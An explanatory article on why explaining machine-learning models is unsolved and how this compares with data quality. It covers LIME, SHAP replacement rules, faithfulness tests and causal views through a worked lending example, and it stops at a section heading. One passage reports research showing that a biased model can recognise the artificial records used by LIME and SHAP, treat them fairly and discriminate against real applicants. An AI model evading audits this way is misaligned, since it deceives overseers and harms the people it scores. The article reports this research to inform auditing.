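# Explainability of machine-learning models: why it is unsolved, and how much it matters beside data quality

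## What does it mean to explain a model, and what is data quality?

Explainability is the degree to which people can get a true and usable account of why a machine-learning model behaves as it does. Such a model is a mathematical function whose details are learned from examples rather than written by a programmer. Banks use these models to score credit applications, hospitals use them to read scans, and chatbots use very large ones to produce text. Many work well, but nobody, including their developers, can reliably say why they produced a particular output. Research on this problem, now usually called explainable AI (XAI), dates back to at least the early 1990s, according to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018).

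Data quality is how well data suit their intended use. It matters because a model learns its behaviour from its data, so faults in the records can lead to bad decisions.

### Fitting a model and checking it

A hypothetical lender wants to predict which applicants will repay. Its record of each past loan holds three inputs (income, existing debt and postcode) and a label, which is the recorded answer (repaid or not repaid). The lender's developers choose a general form for the model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. They then train, or fit, it by running a procedure that changes the parameters, usually in many small steps, to bring the model's predictions on the past loans closer to the labels.

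A model can do well on its training records simply by memorising them, so developers hold some records back. As *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes, they usually split the records at random into training data and test data, and judge how well the model generalises by the gap between its results on the two. Computing those results takes only the predictions and the labels, so a correct prediction counts the same whether the model reached it for a good reason or a bad one.

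### Why a large network contains no readable rule

Suppose first that the lender chooses a simple model, a points score. Everyone starts with 50 points. The model adds 1 point for each £1,000 of income, subtracts 2 for each £1,000 of existing debt, and subtracts 15 if the applicant lives in postcode district B. The lender grants loans at 60 points or more. Anybody can read this model because each number has a clear meaning.

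*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) compares two models that predict mathematics grades, using real data from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. The simple model predicts a pupil's mathematics grade as 10.46 plus 0.77 times the difference between the pupil's Portuguese grade and the average Portuguese grade. The 10.46 is therefore the prediction for a pupil with an average Portuguese grade, and each extra point in Portuguese raises the prediction by 0.77. The second model is a three-layer neural network fitted to all the available facts about the pupils. It reduces the average squared error on the test data from 16.0 to 8.9, though some of that gain presumably comes from the extra inputs and not from the network itself, since the simple model used only one. But it is no longer clear what any single parameter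 stands for. A large weight in the first layer might raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other parameters.

A single weight in a neural network has no meaning by itself, because its effect depends on the rest of the network. The network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, and applies a fixed function to the sum, often one that turns negative sums into zero. Suppose the lender replaces its points score with a network, and existing debt enters one unit with a weight of +2. More debt lowers the score if the next layer multiplies that unit's output by a negative number, and raises it if the number is positive. If a high income has already pushed the unit's sum well below zero, the unit outputs zero and a little more debt changes nothing.

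A patient person could work through the cases in a model with a dozen weights. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions. Developers first fit these weights by having the model predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Training also tends to spread one regularity over many units and to use one unit for several regularities. Freiesleben and colleagues reproduce an example from an image network, where a single unit responds to the heads of cats, the bodies of cars, and bees. They call the analysis of single elements "a hopeless enterprise", which leaves open whether combinations of units are easier to interpret. Developers can print every weight and trace every multiplication, but they lack a much shorter description, in terms that people use, that is still true of the model.

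### Three meanings of "why"

An applicant earns £40,000, owes £10,000 and lives in district B. Her points score is 50 + 40 − 20 − 15 = 55, and the lender refuses her. When she asks why, she could mean at least three things, and an answer to one may be useless for the others.

One way to explain a model is to describe how it computes its score. For the points score, that description is the formula, which holds for every applicant. For a network, it would be an account of what the layers do.

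An explanation of why the lender refused this applicant concerns one case and usually involves a comparison. She would have reached 60 points with debts of £7,500 or an income of £45,000. She would have had 70 if her address were outside district B.

*Is the pattern true of the world?* The formula cannot show whether people in district B repay less often than people elsewhere with the same income and debt, or whether something about living there is the cause. Training rewards any association that helps prediction, whatever produced it. Lipton recounts a model, first described by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was correct in the records, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care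 that kept their risk low.

These distinctions affect which explanation to compute. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. The first credits only inputs that the model uses, while the second also credits inputs correlated with them, even if the model never receives those inputs. The researchers trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and then replaced each applicant's top-ranked inputs with average values, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when the first version supplied the ranking. In another test, they used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The second version recovered more of those 40. A refused applicant therefore needs the first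 version, which is true to the model, while a biologist looking for relevant genes needs the second, which is true to the data. The loan test measured only changes in the model's prediction, not whether applicants became more likely to repay.

Most of the methods in later sections address the model. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) states that explanation methods primarily describe the trained model, secondarily the training data, and least of all the world.

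### Kinds of explanation, and what makes one faithful

The lender can get an explanation in two broad ways. It can use an interpretable-by-design model, such as the points score or a small decision tree, which is simple enough for a person to follow its decision rule directly. Or it can train whatever model predicts best and then use a separate method to explain the result (a post-hoc explanation). Credit scoring has long used interpretable models. Lipton cites a technical report in which FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gives interpretability as a reason for building its scores with logistic regression, which weights and adds up the inputs much as the points score does.

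Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can interpret directly. She reasons that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs while misrepresenting how it works. In her example, a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race. A defendant would then be told that race determined the prediction, even though the original model never used it.

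But a simple type of model isn't always easy to understand. Lipton points out that a long list of rules or a very deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. To be interpretable by design, a model must also be small enough to read.

Explanations can also be global or local. A global explanation covers the whole model ("each pound of debt counts twice as much as each pound of income"), while a local explanation covers one decision ("£2,500 less debt would have been enough"). For the points score, every local explanation can be calculated from the global one. For a network, a local explanation may hold for one applicant and fail for the next.

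Any kind of explanation can be convincing without being true. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what led the model to its prediction. Suppose the lender's network refuses someone because of her postcode, but an automatic letter gives her a convincing explanation that blames her debts. She may spend a year paying them off and then be refused again. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who relies on a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a defendant's risk score, and suggest that this may be the worst case.

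People also cannot detect the problem by reading and rating explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it. Researchers have to use indirect tests, such as deleting the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary between tasks and models. It still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

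The field's vocabulary is also unsettled. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study, 7 of 15 participants treated "explainability" and "interpretability" as interchangeable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes them in *AI RMF 1.0*, its framework for managing AI risks. There, explainability concerns how a system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did and what the output means to the user. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC instead use "explainability" as a single umbrella term in *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025). The sections below do the same, keeping "interpretable" for models that a person can read directly and "mechanistic interpretability" as the established name for research into the internal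 workings of neural networks.

### The parts of data quality

Data quality usually means fitness for use, a definition that *A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning* (2024) takes from the information-systems researchers Wang and Strong. The same records can therefore be good for one purpose and bad for another. The lender's files may be adequate for sending out bills but poor for predicting repayment. Researchers divide data quality into dimensions in many ways, and *Data quality dimensions for fair AI* (2023) finds no universal definition for each dimension. Five kinds of fault are enough to compare data quality with explainability.

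A label error is a false answer recorded for an example in the data. For example, a borrower pays on time, but a clerk credits the money to another account, so the file shows a default. Such an error pulls the model towards a wrong pattern if it is in the training data, and makes a correct prediction count as a mistake if it is in the test data.

Wrong input values give a model false facts to predict from. If someone types an income of £40,000 as £4,000, the points score drops by 36. Rudin describes this problem in COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use, which requires more than 130 entries per person. She calculates that if typists get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of the forms contain at least one error. (With exactly 130 entries and independent errors, the share is about 73%.) Such errors can also occur after training, when a sound model receives a form with wrong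 entries.

Missing groups are people or cases that the model will be used on but that hardly appear in the records. If the lender used to accept only salaried staff, it has almost no evidence about the self-employed, but the model will still score them. Some of this gap is built into lending, because the lender never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. Old records can leave a similar gap because they include no loans made under present conditions.

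A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no valid link to it. Suppose the lender's office in district B failed to send payment reminders for two years, and many borrowers there missed instalments as a result. The labels and postcodes are all correct, but the model learns to take 15 points from people in district B because of the office's failure, and it will keep doing so after the office starts sending reminders again.

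Unknown origin means that nobody can establish where the data came from or how it was produced. If the lender buys 50,000 old loan records from a firm that has since closed, it has no one to ask whether "repaid" includes borrowers who settled for half of what they owed. One practitioner in *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) could not trace the source and history of a system's data, and the system became unreliable and hard to maintain.

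Ordinary testing can miss most of these faults. When developers draw the test data at random from the same file as the training data, both sets lack the same groups and contain the same shortcut, so a model that has learned the shortcut scores well by using it. NIST therefore asks for test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. The lender cannot assemble such a set from its old files alone.

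Now suppose the lender learns that many of the people it refused in district B went on to repay loans from another bank. It could examine the model or its own records. A faithful explanation of the model would reveal the 15-point deduction, but not whether the deduction reflects the borrowers or the missing reminders. A careful audit of the records might uncover the missing reminders without anyone examining the model, if someone thought to look at how that office had worked. Both take money and skilled people, and the lender may not be able to afford both. If a model behaves badly, is it better to understand the model or to fix its data?

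## Why do researchers disagree about what counts as an explanation?

A lender that repairs its records can measure the benefit by retraining its model and counting the errors on a trustworthy test set. It has no comparable way to measure the benefit of explaining the model, because researchers disagree about what an explanation is and what it should achieve.

### Two early attempts to settle the question

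In 2016 Lipton noticed that researchers often called a model interpretable without defining the term. After reading the literature, he concluded that it had no fixed meaning. Researchers wanted interpretability for several reasons, including trust, clues about causes and checks on fairness, and even trust could mean different things. If trusting a model means expecting accurate predictions, test results are enough and an explanation adds nothing. If it means being willing to hand over decisions, it also matters which cases the model gets wrong. A model that fails only on cases people also get wrong does no worse than they would, but one that fails on cases they find easy may always need supervision.

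Lipton also separated properties that other writers had treated as one: whether a person can work through a model's whole calculation, state what each part means, or prove that training will reach a single solution. Linear models, such as the points score, come with such a proof, but nobody could work through a linear model with thousands of inputs. Individual weights can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age or weak immunity. Lipton therefore asked anyone who calls a model interpretable to say in which sense.

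A year later, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) asked how researchers should test explanations. They defined interpretability as the ability to explain something or present it in understandable terms to a human, but acknowledged that a formal definition of explanation remained elusive. They wrote that most evaluation at the time relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it."

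Doshi-Velez and Kim didn't think every system needs explaining. A machine that sorts letters by postal code can do without an explanation, because its mistakes matter little or because long use has shown that it works. The need arises when developers cannot write down everything they want from a system, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call incompleteness and distinguish from uncertainty. A lender with too few records faces uncertainty, and it can estimate how far off its predictions may be. It can't make such an estimate for a form of discrimination it has overlooked, but an explanation might reveal the problem.

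They proposed three levels of testing. At the most demanding level, experts do their real work. For the lender, loan officers would judge real applications with and without explanations, and researchers would count the bad decisions they catch. A less demanding test gives lay people a simpler task, such as reading an explanation and predicting what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. The least demanding test involves no people. Researchers compute a proxy, such as the number of inputs an explanation mentions, on the assumption that shorter explanations are easier to use.

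The cheap tests are informative only if they predict results in real work, and Doshi-Velez and Kim left this as an open problem. They suggested building a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in each cell, then searching it for factors that make tasks alike. Filling the table would be expensive because every cell would need its own experiment in a real application.

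### What researchers publish and what practitioners use

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have built explanation methods before deciding what the methods are for. They make this case in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. Rudin, a co-author, argues for models that people can read directly.

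To support this, they had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers. The papers came from ICML and two other leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, in 2023–2024 (the detailed results also list ICLR 2025). It classed 77% as mainly proposing a new method. Only 11% gave a formal definition of what they were trying to achieve, and 11% included a user study, though 56% claimed to test faithfulness. About 2% concerned data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's output. (The detailed results put this share at 2.7%.)

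The language model recorded what papers claimed, without judging whether the claims were sound. As a check, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen paper-and-question pairs themselves and agreed with the model on 22 of them (88%). With so few pairs, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The finding that most papers propose methods would hold even with errors of that size. The 11% figures are less certain, because a model that wrongly answered "yes" 12% of the time would report a similar share even if no paper had run a user study. Half the papers claimed to be mainly about interpretable-by-design models and only a quarter about post-hoc explanations, although Moshkovitz and colleagues mostly criticize post-hoc methods. When they applied the same procedure to 187 papers from two conferences on computer vision and language, the share with user studies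 was higher, at 19–20%, but formal definitions were even rarer.

They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods. Together, the respondents named 40 different methods. More had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%) than because rigorous research supported it (29.4%). For 44.1%, one difficulty was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality. Most still said explanations had helped them, 44.1% significantly and 32.4% moderately.

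In a group of 34, these shares amount to 15 people who could not check quality and 26 who found explanations at least moderately helpful, so at least seven people were in both groups. Those people may have been right, since an explanation can draw someone's attention to an odd pattern that they then confirm by other means. But five respondents assumed without checking that their explanations were correct because they matched their expectations, and a plausible but false explanation would match them too. The survey is weak evidence about what happens in banks and hospitals, because the sample is small and 70.6% of it came from academia and only 17.6% from industry. People who had found explanations useful may also have been more willing to take part, as Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge.

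Respondents' most common goals were understanding patterns in a dataset and enhancing trust, each named by 58.8%. But only 8.8% had used data attribution, while 70.6% had used feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to a prediction and so mainly describes the model. Many respondents were apparently trying to learn about their data through a model.

### Four missing foundations

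Moshkovitz and colleagues blame this state of affairs on four gaps, in definitions, properties, evaluation and use.

Researchers have no shared definition of an explanation. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four definitions from work on software systems. Köhl and colleagues require an explanation to make its audience understand something, while Chazette requires only that it contribute to understanding. A letter that lists three important inputs might meet Chazette's definition but not Köhl's. As Leue and colleagues summarise them, none of the four definitions separately requires the information to be true, and the paper proposes adding correctness as a requirement.

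Many methods also have settings whose meaning nobody has defined. LIME, a feature-attribution method, explains a decision by fitting a simple formula to the model's outputs on similar cases. Someone has to choose how similar those cases must be, and researchers have not agreed on what that choice means for the explanation.

Moshkovitz and colleagues give counterfactual explanations as a better example, because these have a precise aim, which is to find the smallest change to the input that would alter the output. But someone must still decide what "smallest" means. The applicant with 55 points could reach 60 by cutting her debts by £2,500 or raising her income by £5,000. The change in debt is smaller in pounds, but it is 25% of what she owes, while the change in income is 12.5% of what she earns. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving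 Data*, reports that even very similar methods can produce quite different counterfactuals, and that no method is best on every measure.

It is also unclear which properties an explanation needs. Faithfulness is usually necessary, but a perfectly faithful counterfactual is useless to an applicant if it requires the applicant to be younger. Similarly, a map of the image regions that most influenced a model may correctly mark a lesion the radiologist had already found on a mammogram, without helping with diagnosis or treatment.

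Researchers can test faithfulness in several ways. Besides deleting the inputs that an explanation ranks highest for one case, they can remove those inputs from all the data, train a new model and see whether accuracy falls. They can also replace the model's learned numbers with random ones and see whether the explanation changes, as it should if it depends on what the model learned. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a method can pass some of these tests and fail others.

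Suppose the lender's records hold both annual income and monthly pay, which carry the same information, and its model uses only annual income. An explanation correctly ranks annual income first. Replacing an applicant's income with the average changes her score, so the explanation passes the deletion test. But if the lender removes annual income from all its records and trains a new model, the new model uses monthly pay and is just as accurate. The explanation fails the retraining test even though it described the original model correctly.

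A worthless method can also pass a test. For example, a method could rank inputs by how far they are from the average, without using the model. For an applicant with unusually large debts, it would rank debt first, and it would pass the replacement test because changing her debts to the average changes her score a lot. Only the randomisation test reveals the fault, because the ranking stays the same when the model's numbers are replaced with random ones. A claim that a method is faithful therefore means little unless its author names the test. Researchers have also found that attribution methods contradict one another in practice.

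The third gap is in evaluation, where automated measures dominate. A common one is fidelity, which is how closely an explanation's predictions match the model's. Stefanowski cites experiments in which Guidotti compared explanations with the correct ones. Rule-based methods failed to recover all the relevant inputs as the number of inputs grew, and methods that score inputs omitted or misweighted some of the relevant ones. He concluded that high fidelity can be a misleading goal.

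Asking people which explanation they like has a different weakness. Stefanowski describes a survey from Zofia Frackowiak's master's thesis, in which 148 people chose the best explanations of how a network had recognised animals in photographs. One of three methods won with 1,045 points, against 763 and 643 for the others. But people's choices were correlated with the features they expected to matter, such as a tiger's stripes, so the votes measured plausibility and could not show whether the network had used the stripes.

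Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest a compromise between automated measures and full trials. Researchers would pick a task, test with people whether higher scores on the automated measure go with better performance, and rely on the measure for that task only if they do. This would supply the link between levels of evaluation that Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted, but only for one task at a time.

The last gap concerns use, because most methods show something about a model without specifying who may change what in response. The lender's developers can retrain the model and a loan officer may be able to override it, but an applicant can only appeal or change her own circumstances. In the survey, 38.2% of respondents had trouble fitting explanations into their existing work. The problem extends to language models. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features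 that people may be able to name, but they have done worse than simpler methods at changing behaviour.

Moshkovitz and colleagues turn these points into a five-point checklist for papers:

- The paper defines its goal precisely, for a stated use and audience.
- An experiment could prove its main claim wrong.
- It tests faithfulness in a way that fits the goal, and does not offer a picture as proof.
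- It names a concrete application, which "helps trust" is not.
- It tests the method with its intended users in the intended setting, or uses a proxy that researchers have validated for that task.

Earlier papers have met each of these points separately, but Moshkovitz and colleagues concede that perhaps none has met all five.

### Is explanation really a question about causes?

In *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) argues instead that a correct explanation does exist, and that it is the causal model that governs the system. He uses structural causal models, which have four parts: the variables inside the system (V), the outside influences on them (U), equations that give each variable's value from its causes (F), and the probabilities of the outside influences, P(U).

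Such a model can answer questions that records alone cannot. The lender's files show how often borrowers in district B repay, which is P(repaid | district = B). The causal question is how often people would repay if someone moved them there, written P(repaid | do(district = B)). The "do" means that someone sets the district, overriding whatever usually decides where people live. The two numbers differ if, for example, people with insecure jobs are more likely to live in B. Working out whether a borrower who defaulted would have repaid in another district takes three steps: infer her other circumstances from what happened, change her district in the model, and recalculate the outcome.

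Karimi proves that the true causal model is sufficient to answer six basic questions about data, models and decisions, and that any other causal model gets at least one of them wrong. But he counts an answer as accurate only if it matches the true causal model, and he assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. The second result follows directly from these two premises. He replies that the theorems describe an ideal that researchers rarely know but keep trying to approach, like the best theoretically possible predictor.

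Rudin separates explaining a model from explaining the world, and the causal argument is less helpful for explaining the model. A network's equations already form a complete causal model of the network. The lender can change the debt figure on an application and recalculate the score without knowing why people default. But Karimi himself says that tracing billions of internal parts is beyond human comprehension, so having that causal model is not enough.

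His argument is stronger when someone acts on an explanation. Take an applicant outside district B who earns £25,000 and owes £10,000. She has 55 points and, according to a correct counterfactual, another £5,000 of income would be enough. She finds a job that pays £5,000 more, but she has to move to district B for it, and her score falls to 45. The explanation was faithful to the model but didn't account for the connection between her income and her address.

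Those connections are hard to find because methods that infer causes from records usually assume that no hidden factor influences two of the variables, and they may need enormous samples. Even unlimited records can fit several causal models. For example, if address affects income and income affects repayment, the records can show the same statistical dependences as if income affected both address and repayment. Karimi accepts that explanations based on correlation may be good enough for spotting biases or anomalies, but argues for approximate causal models where the stakes are high. He also reports the objection that people explain events with richer ideas, such as objects and forces, that his equations can't easily express.

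### Does the field need the concept at all?

The philosopher Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that a better definition would help. According to *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020), she considers the search for definitions misguided because it treats every problem with opaque models as a lack of transparency, when there are other ways to solve them. For instance, a lender worried about unfair refusals can compare refusal rates and later repayments between groups without examining the model's internal workings. Doshi-Velez and Kim lend this view some support by observing that research on fairness and privacy flourished once researchers had formally defined those goals, without needing interpretability.

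Erasmus and colleagues find the claim about other solutions compelling but deny that it is a reason to stop defining terms. They think the confusion comes from treating explanation and understanding as the same thing. On the accounts of explanation that philosophers of science have long used, they argue, a full list of a network's calculations does explain its output, and a longer list is harder to understand but no less of an explanation. They use "interpretation" only for turning one explanation into a more understandable one. Prasetya objects that on accounts that value explanations for unifying many facts, added complexity can destroy an explanation. Erasmus and Brunet (2022) answer this objection in *Interpretability and Unification*.

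Their distinction is tidy, but it doesn't help the refused applicant. She needs an explanation she can understand, which usually means one that leaves things out. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends explanations that favour understanding over completeness, and even over realism, as broadly the right approach to deep networks. *Position: In Defence of Post-Hoc Explainability* (2024) makes a similar case for science, where researchers can check an interpretation against further evidence. A refused applicant usually can't do this, so the argument applies to lending only if someone else checks the explanation for her.

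Others would keep the concept but narrow it. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, proposes sorting kinds of interpretability by which part of machine learning someone wants to explain and which part they use to explain it. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity in medical models is a problem only where it threatens a particular purpose, such as ensuring a model works on new patients or helping clinicians use it well. On this view, the lender would first say what it fears from an opaque model, then ask whether an explanation or some other check better addresses that fear. Sarkar, a Microsoft researcher, goes further, suggesting that explanations may never catch up with the complexity of models and that this matters less than it seems.

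### Can theory wait?

Some researchers see no need to agree on what counts as an explanation before developing methods. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, advanced through methods that worked long before anyone understood why, and its theory is still incomplete. Research on explainability may advance in the same way.

Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that progress in deep learning was clear because anyone could see predictive accuracy rise on shared tests. Explanation research has no equivalent measure, so they expect more methods to add to the confusion. Some worry that many current methods are too flawed to be worth formalising, but Moshkovitz and colleagues use "foundations" to mean goals and tests for future methods more than theorems about existing ones. They don't ask anyone to stop developing methods, and they exempt research on the inner workings of models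 that aims only at scientific understanding.

Their reply also suggests how methods could come before an agreed definition. A field can make progress without one if it has an outcome to count. Researchers could plant known faults in a set of lending models, give each group of developers a different explanation method or none, and count how many faults each group finds. That would show which methods help developers find those kinds of fault, though the best method for this task might still be useless to an applicant who wants to know why the lender refused her.

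## How far can explanations of single predictions be trusted?

A refused applicant wants an explanation of one decision. The usual tools for explaining it alter her application, run the altered versions through the model and record how the output changes. Some report feature attributions and others report counterfactuals.

### LIME fits a simple formula near one case

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which approximates a complicated model with a simple formula around a single case. Suppose the lender now uses a network, and the network gives 55 points to an applicant who earns £40,000, owes £10,000 and lives in district B. LIME explains the score in four steps:

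1. It makes many altered copies of her application, with other incomes, debts and districts. (For a text, the copies leave out some of the words. For a photograph, they grey out patches.)
2. It runs each copy through the network and records the score.
3. It gives each copy a weight, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the real application and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
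4. It fits a formula much like a points score to the results, with the closest copies counting most.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple formula g that minimises

Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the network, z is an altered copy and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on how many inputs g may use. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

The result depends on σ, which somebody has to choose. Suppose the network adds a point for each extra £1,000 of income up to £45,000 and nothing beyond that. With a small σ, nearly all the weight falls on copies with incomes near £40,000, and LIME gives income a coefficient of about 1. With a large σ, many copies with incomes above £45,000 also get substantial weight, so the coefficient drops even though the network and the applicant are the same.

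Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no straight-line formula will fit if the model's output bends sharply even close to the case. They suggested measuring how well the formula fits and showing the user the result. They also noted that the formula cannot express some behaviour. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of patches can explain the label, because the tone covers the whole picture.

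### SHAP divides the score among the inputs

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which assigns each input a share of the gap between one applicant's score and the average score. It calculates the shares using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players who contributed different amounts.

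Imagine revealing the applicant's details one at a time. With nothing revealed, the best guess at her score is the average. Each new detail moves the guess, and after the last one the guess equals her actual score. The size of a move can depend on what came before it, so SHAP averages each input's moves over every possible order. For input i, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

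The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. M is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are available. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

The original points score starts at 50, adds 1 point per £1,000 of income, and subtracts 2 points per £1,000 of debt and 15 for living in district B. Suppose the average applicant earns £35,000 and owes £8,000, and one applicant in five lives in district B. The average score is then 50 + 35 − 16 − 3 = 66. If SHAP treats the inputs as independent, each input's attribution is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. The applicant gets +5 for income, −4 for debt and −12 for district. Adding these to the average gives the applicant's score, 66 + 5 − 4 − 12 = 55.

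Lundberg and Lee wanted attributions to have three properties. They should add up to the prediction. Missing inputs should get an attribution of zero. And if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's attribution should not fall. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up one score per input, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME's usual weights don't produce Shapley values, but Lundberg and Lee found weights that do, and the resulting method is called Kernel SHAP.

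The proof takes v as given. Few models accept an application with blanks, so someone must decide what to substitute for the inputs not yet revealed, and the three properties don't determine that choice.

### One postcode, two attributions

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example small enough to work by hand, adapted here to the lender. Let x1 be 1 if an applicant has missed a payment, and let x2 be 1 if she lives in district B. Each is 1 for half of all applicants. The two always match in the records, so everyone in district B has missed a payment and nobody elsewhere has. The model outputs x1, where 1 means refusal, and ignores x2.

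An applicant with (1,1) gets an output of 1, while the average is 0.5. SHAP divides the difference of 0.5 between the two inputs. With neither input revealed, v is 0.5. With x1 alone or both inputs revealed, v is 1. It is difficult to determine v when only x2 is revealed, because the model can't run without a value for x1.

One rule is to draw x1 from all applicants, regardless of district. Half of them have missed a payment, so v is 0.5. The other rule is to draw x1 only from applicants who match what is already revealed. She lives in district B, where everyone has missed a payment, so v is 1.

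| | Independent replacement | Replacement that follows the correlations |
|---|---|---|
| x1 revealed first | x1 adds 0.5, x2 adds 0 | x1 adds 0.5, x2 adds 0 |
| x2 revealed first | x2 adds 0, x1 adds 0.5 | x2 adds 0.5, x1 adds 0 |
| Average for x1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average for x2 (the postcode) | 0 | 0.25 |

Both columns follow the Shapley formula and add up to 0.5. But an auditor reading the left column will conclude that the postcode did not affect the refusal, while one reading the right column will conclude that it mattered as much as the missed payment.

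The left column correctly shows what the model uses, which the right column can't do. If the lender swapped the model for one that outputs x2 and refuses people purely for their postcode, the left column would change to 0 and 0.5, but the right column would still show 0.25 and 0.25, because the two models agree on everyone in the records. The right column does reflect the fact that all the refusals are in district B, which the left column misses. An auditor could also find that out without SHAP, by comparing refusal rates in the two districts (100% and 0%).

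Chen and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They trained a linear model on American health-survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model did not receive body mass index (BMI), but attributions that follow the correlations still gave BMI a share because it is correlated with waist size and the other inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could reveal when a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive input that its developers left out, though ordinary correlation analysis can also do this.

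### Which replacement rule is right?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the correlated rule, but that is hard to compute, so they approximated it by treating inputs as independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is itself the right method. They reason that a model's inputs cause its output, so the way to measure one input's influence is to set its value and let the others vary as they usually do. They wrote partly to dissuade other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by following the correlations more closely.

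Independent replacement creates people who don't exist, such as the example's residents of district B who have never missed a payment. A network's output for such a person may be almost arbitrary, because nothing in training constrained it. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the correlated rule in risk management for this reason. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious faults in both rules. The correlated rule, for instance, requires a further model of how the inputs relate, and that model may be wrong.

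A dishonest lender could also exploit the impossible applicants. A biased model could recognise artificial records and treat them fairly while discriminating against real people, and a method that relies on artificial records would then describe the fair behaviour. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites 2020 work by Slack and colleagues showing that LIME and SHAP can be manipulated in this way. An attribution that a lender computes on its own model is therefore weak evidence of fairness if the lender has a reason to cheat.

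Recent work mostly describes what each rule measures and no longer looks for one correct rule. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the choice of rule as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based methods. *Null importance* (2026) points out that each rule defines "this input doesn't matter" differently. An input can be useless to a model that has all the others and still get a nonzero Shapley value, because it would help if one of the others were missing.

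*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives three conditions that are together enough for Shapley values to match the evidence in the lender's data. The model's probabilities must be correct for the population, the values that replace hidden inputs must follow the correlations between inputs, and the averaging must use probabilities. Many credit models work in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of default and the chance of repayment. Suppose the inputs revealed so far leave two equally likely cases, one with log odds of 0 (a 50% chance of default) and one with log odds of 4 (about 98%). Averaging the chances gives 74%, but averaging the log odds gives 2, which is a chance of 88%. Two analysts who agree on the replacement rule can therefore report different attributions if one averages probabilities and the other averages log odds.

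The same work also describes explaining a refusal by filling the gaps with values from an applicant who passed. If the refused applicant (55 points) is compared with an accepted one (80 points) who also earns £40,000 but owes £5,000 and lives outside district B, income gets 0, debt −10 and district −15. Income had been worth +5 against the average applicant.

### Counterfactuals search for the smallest change

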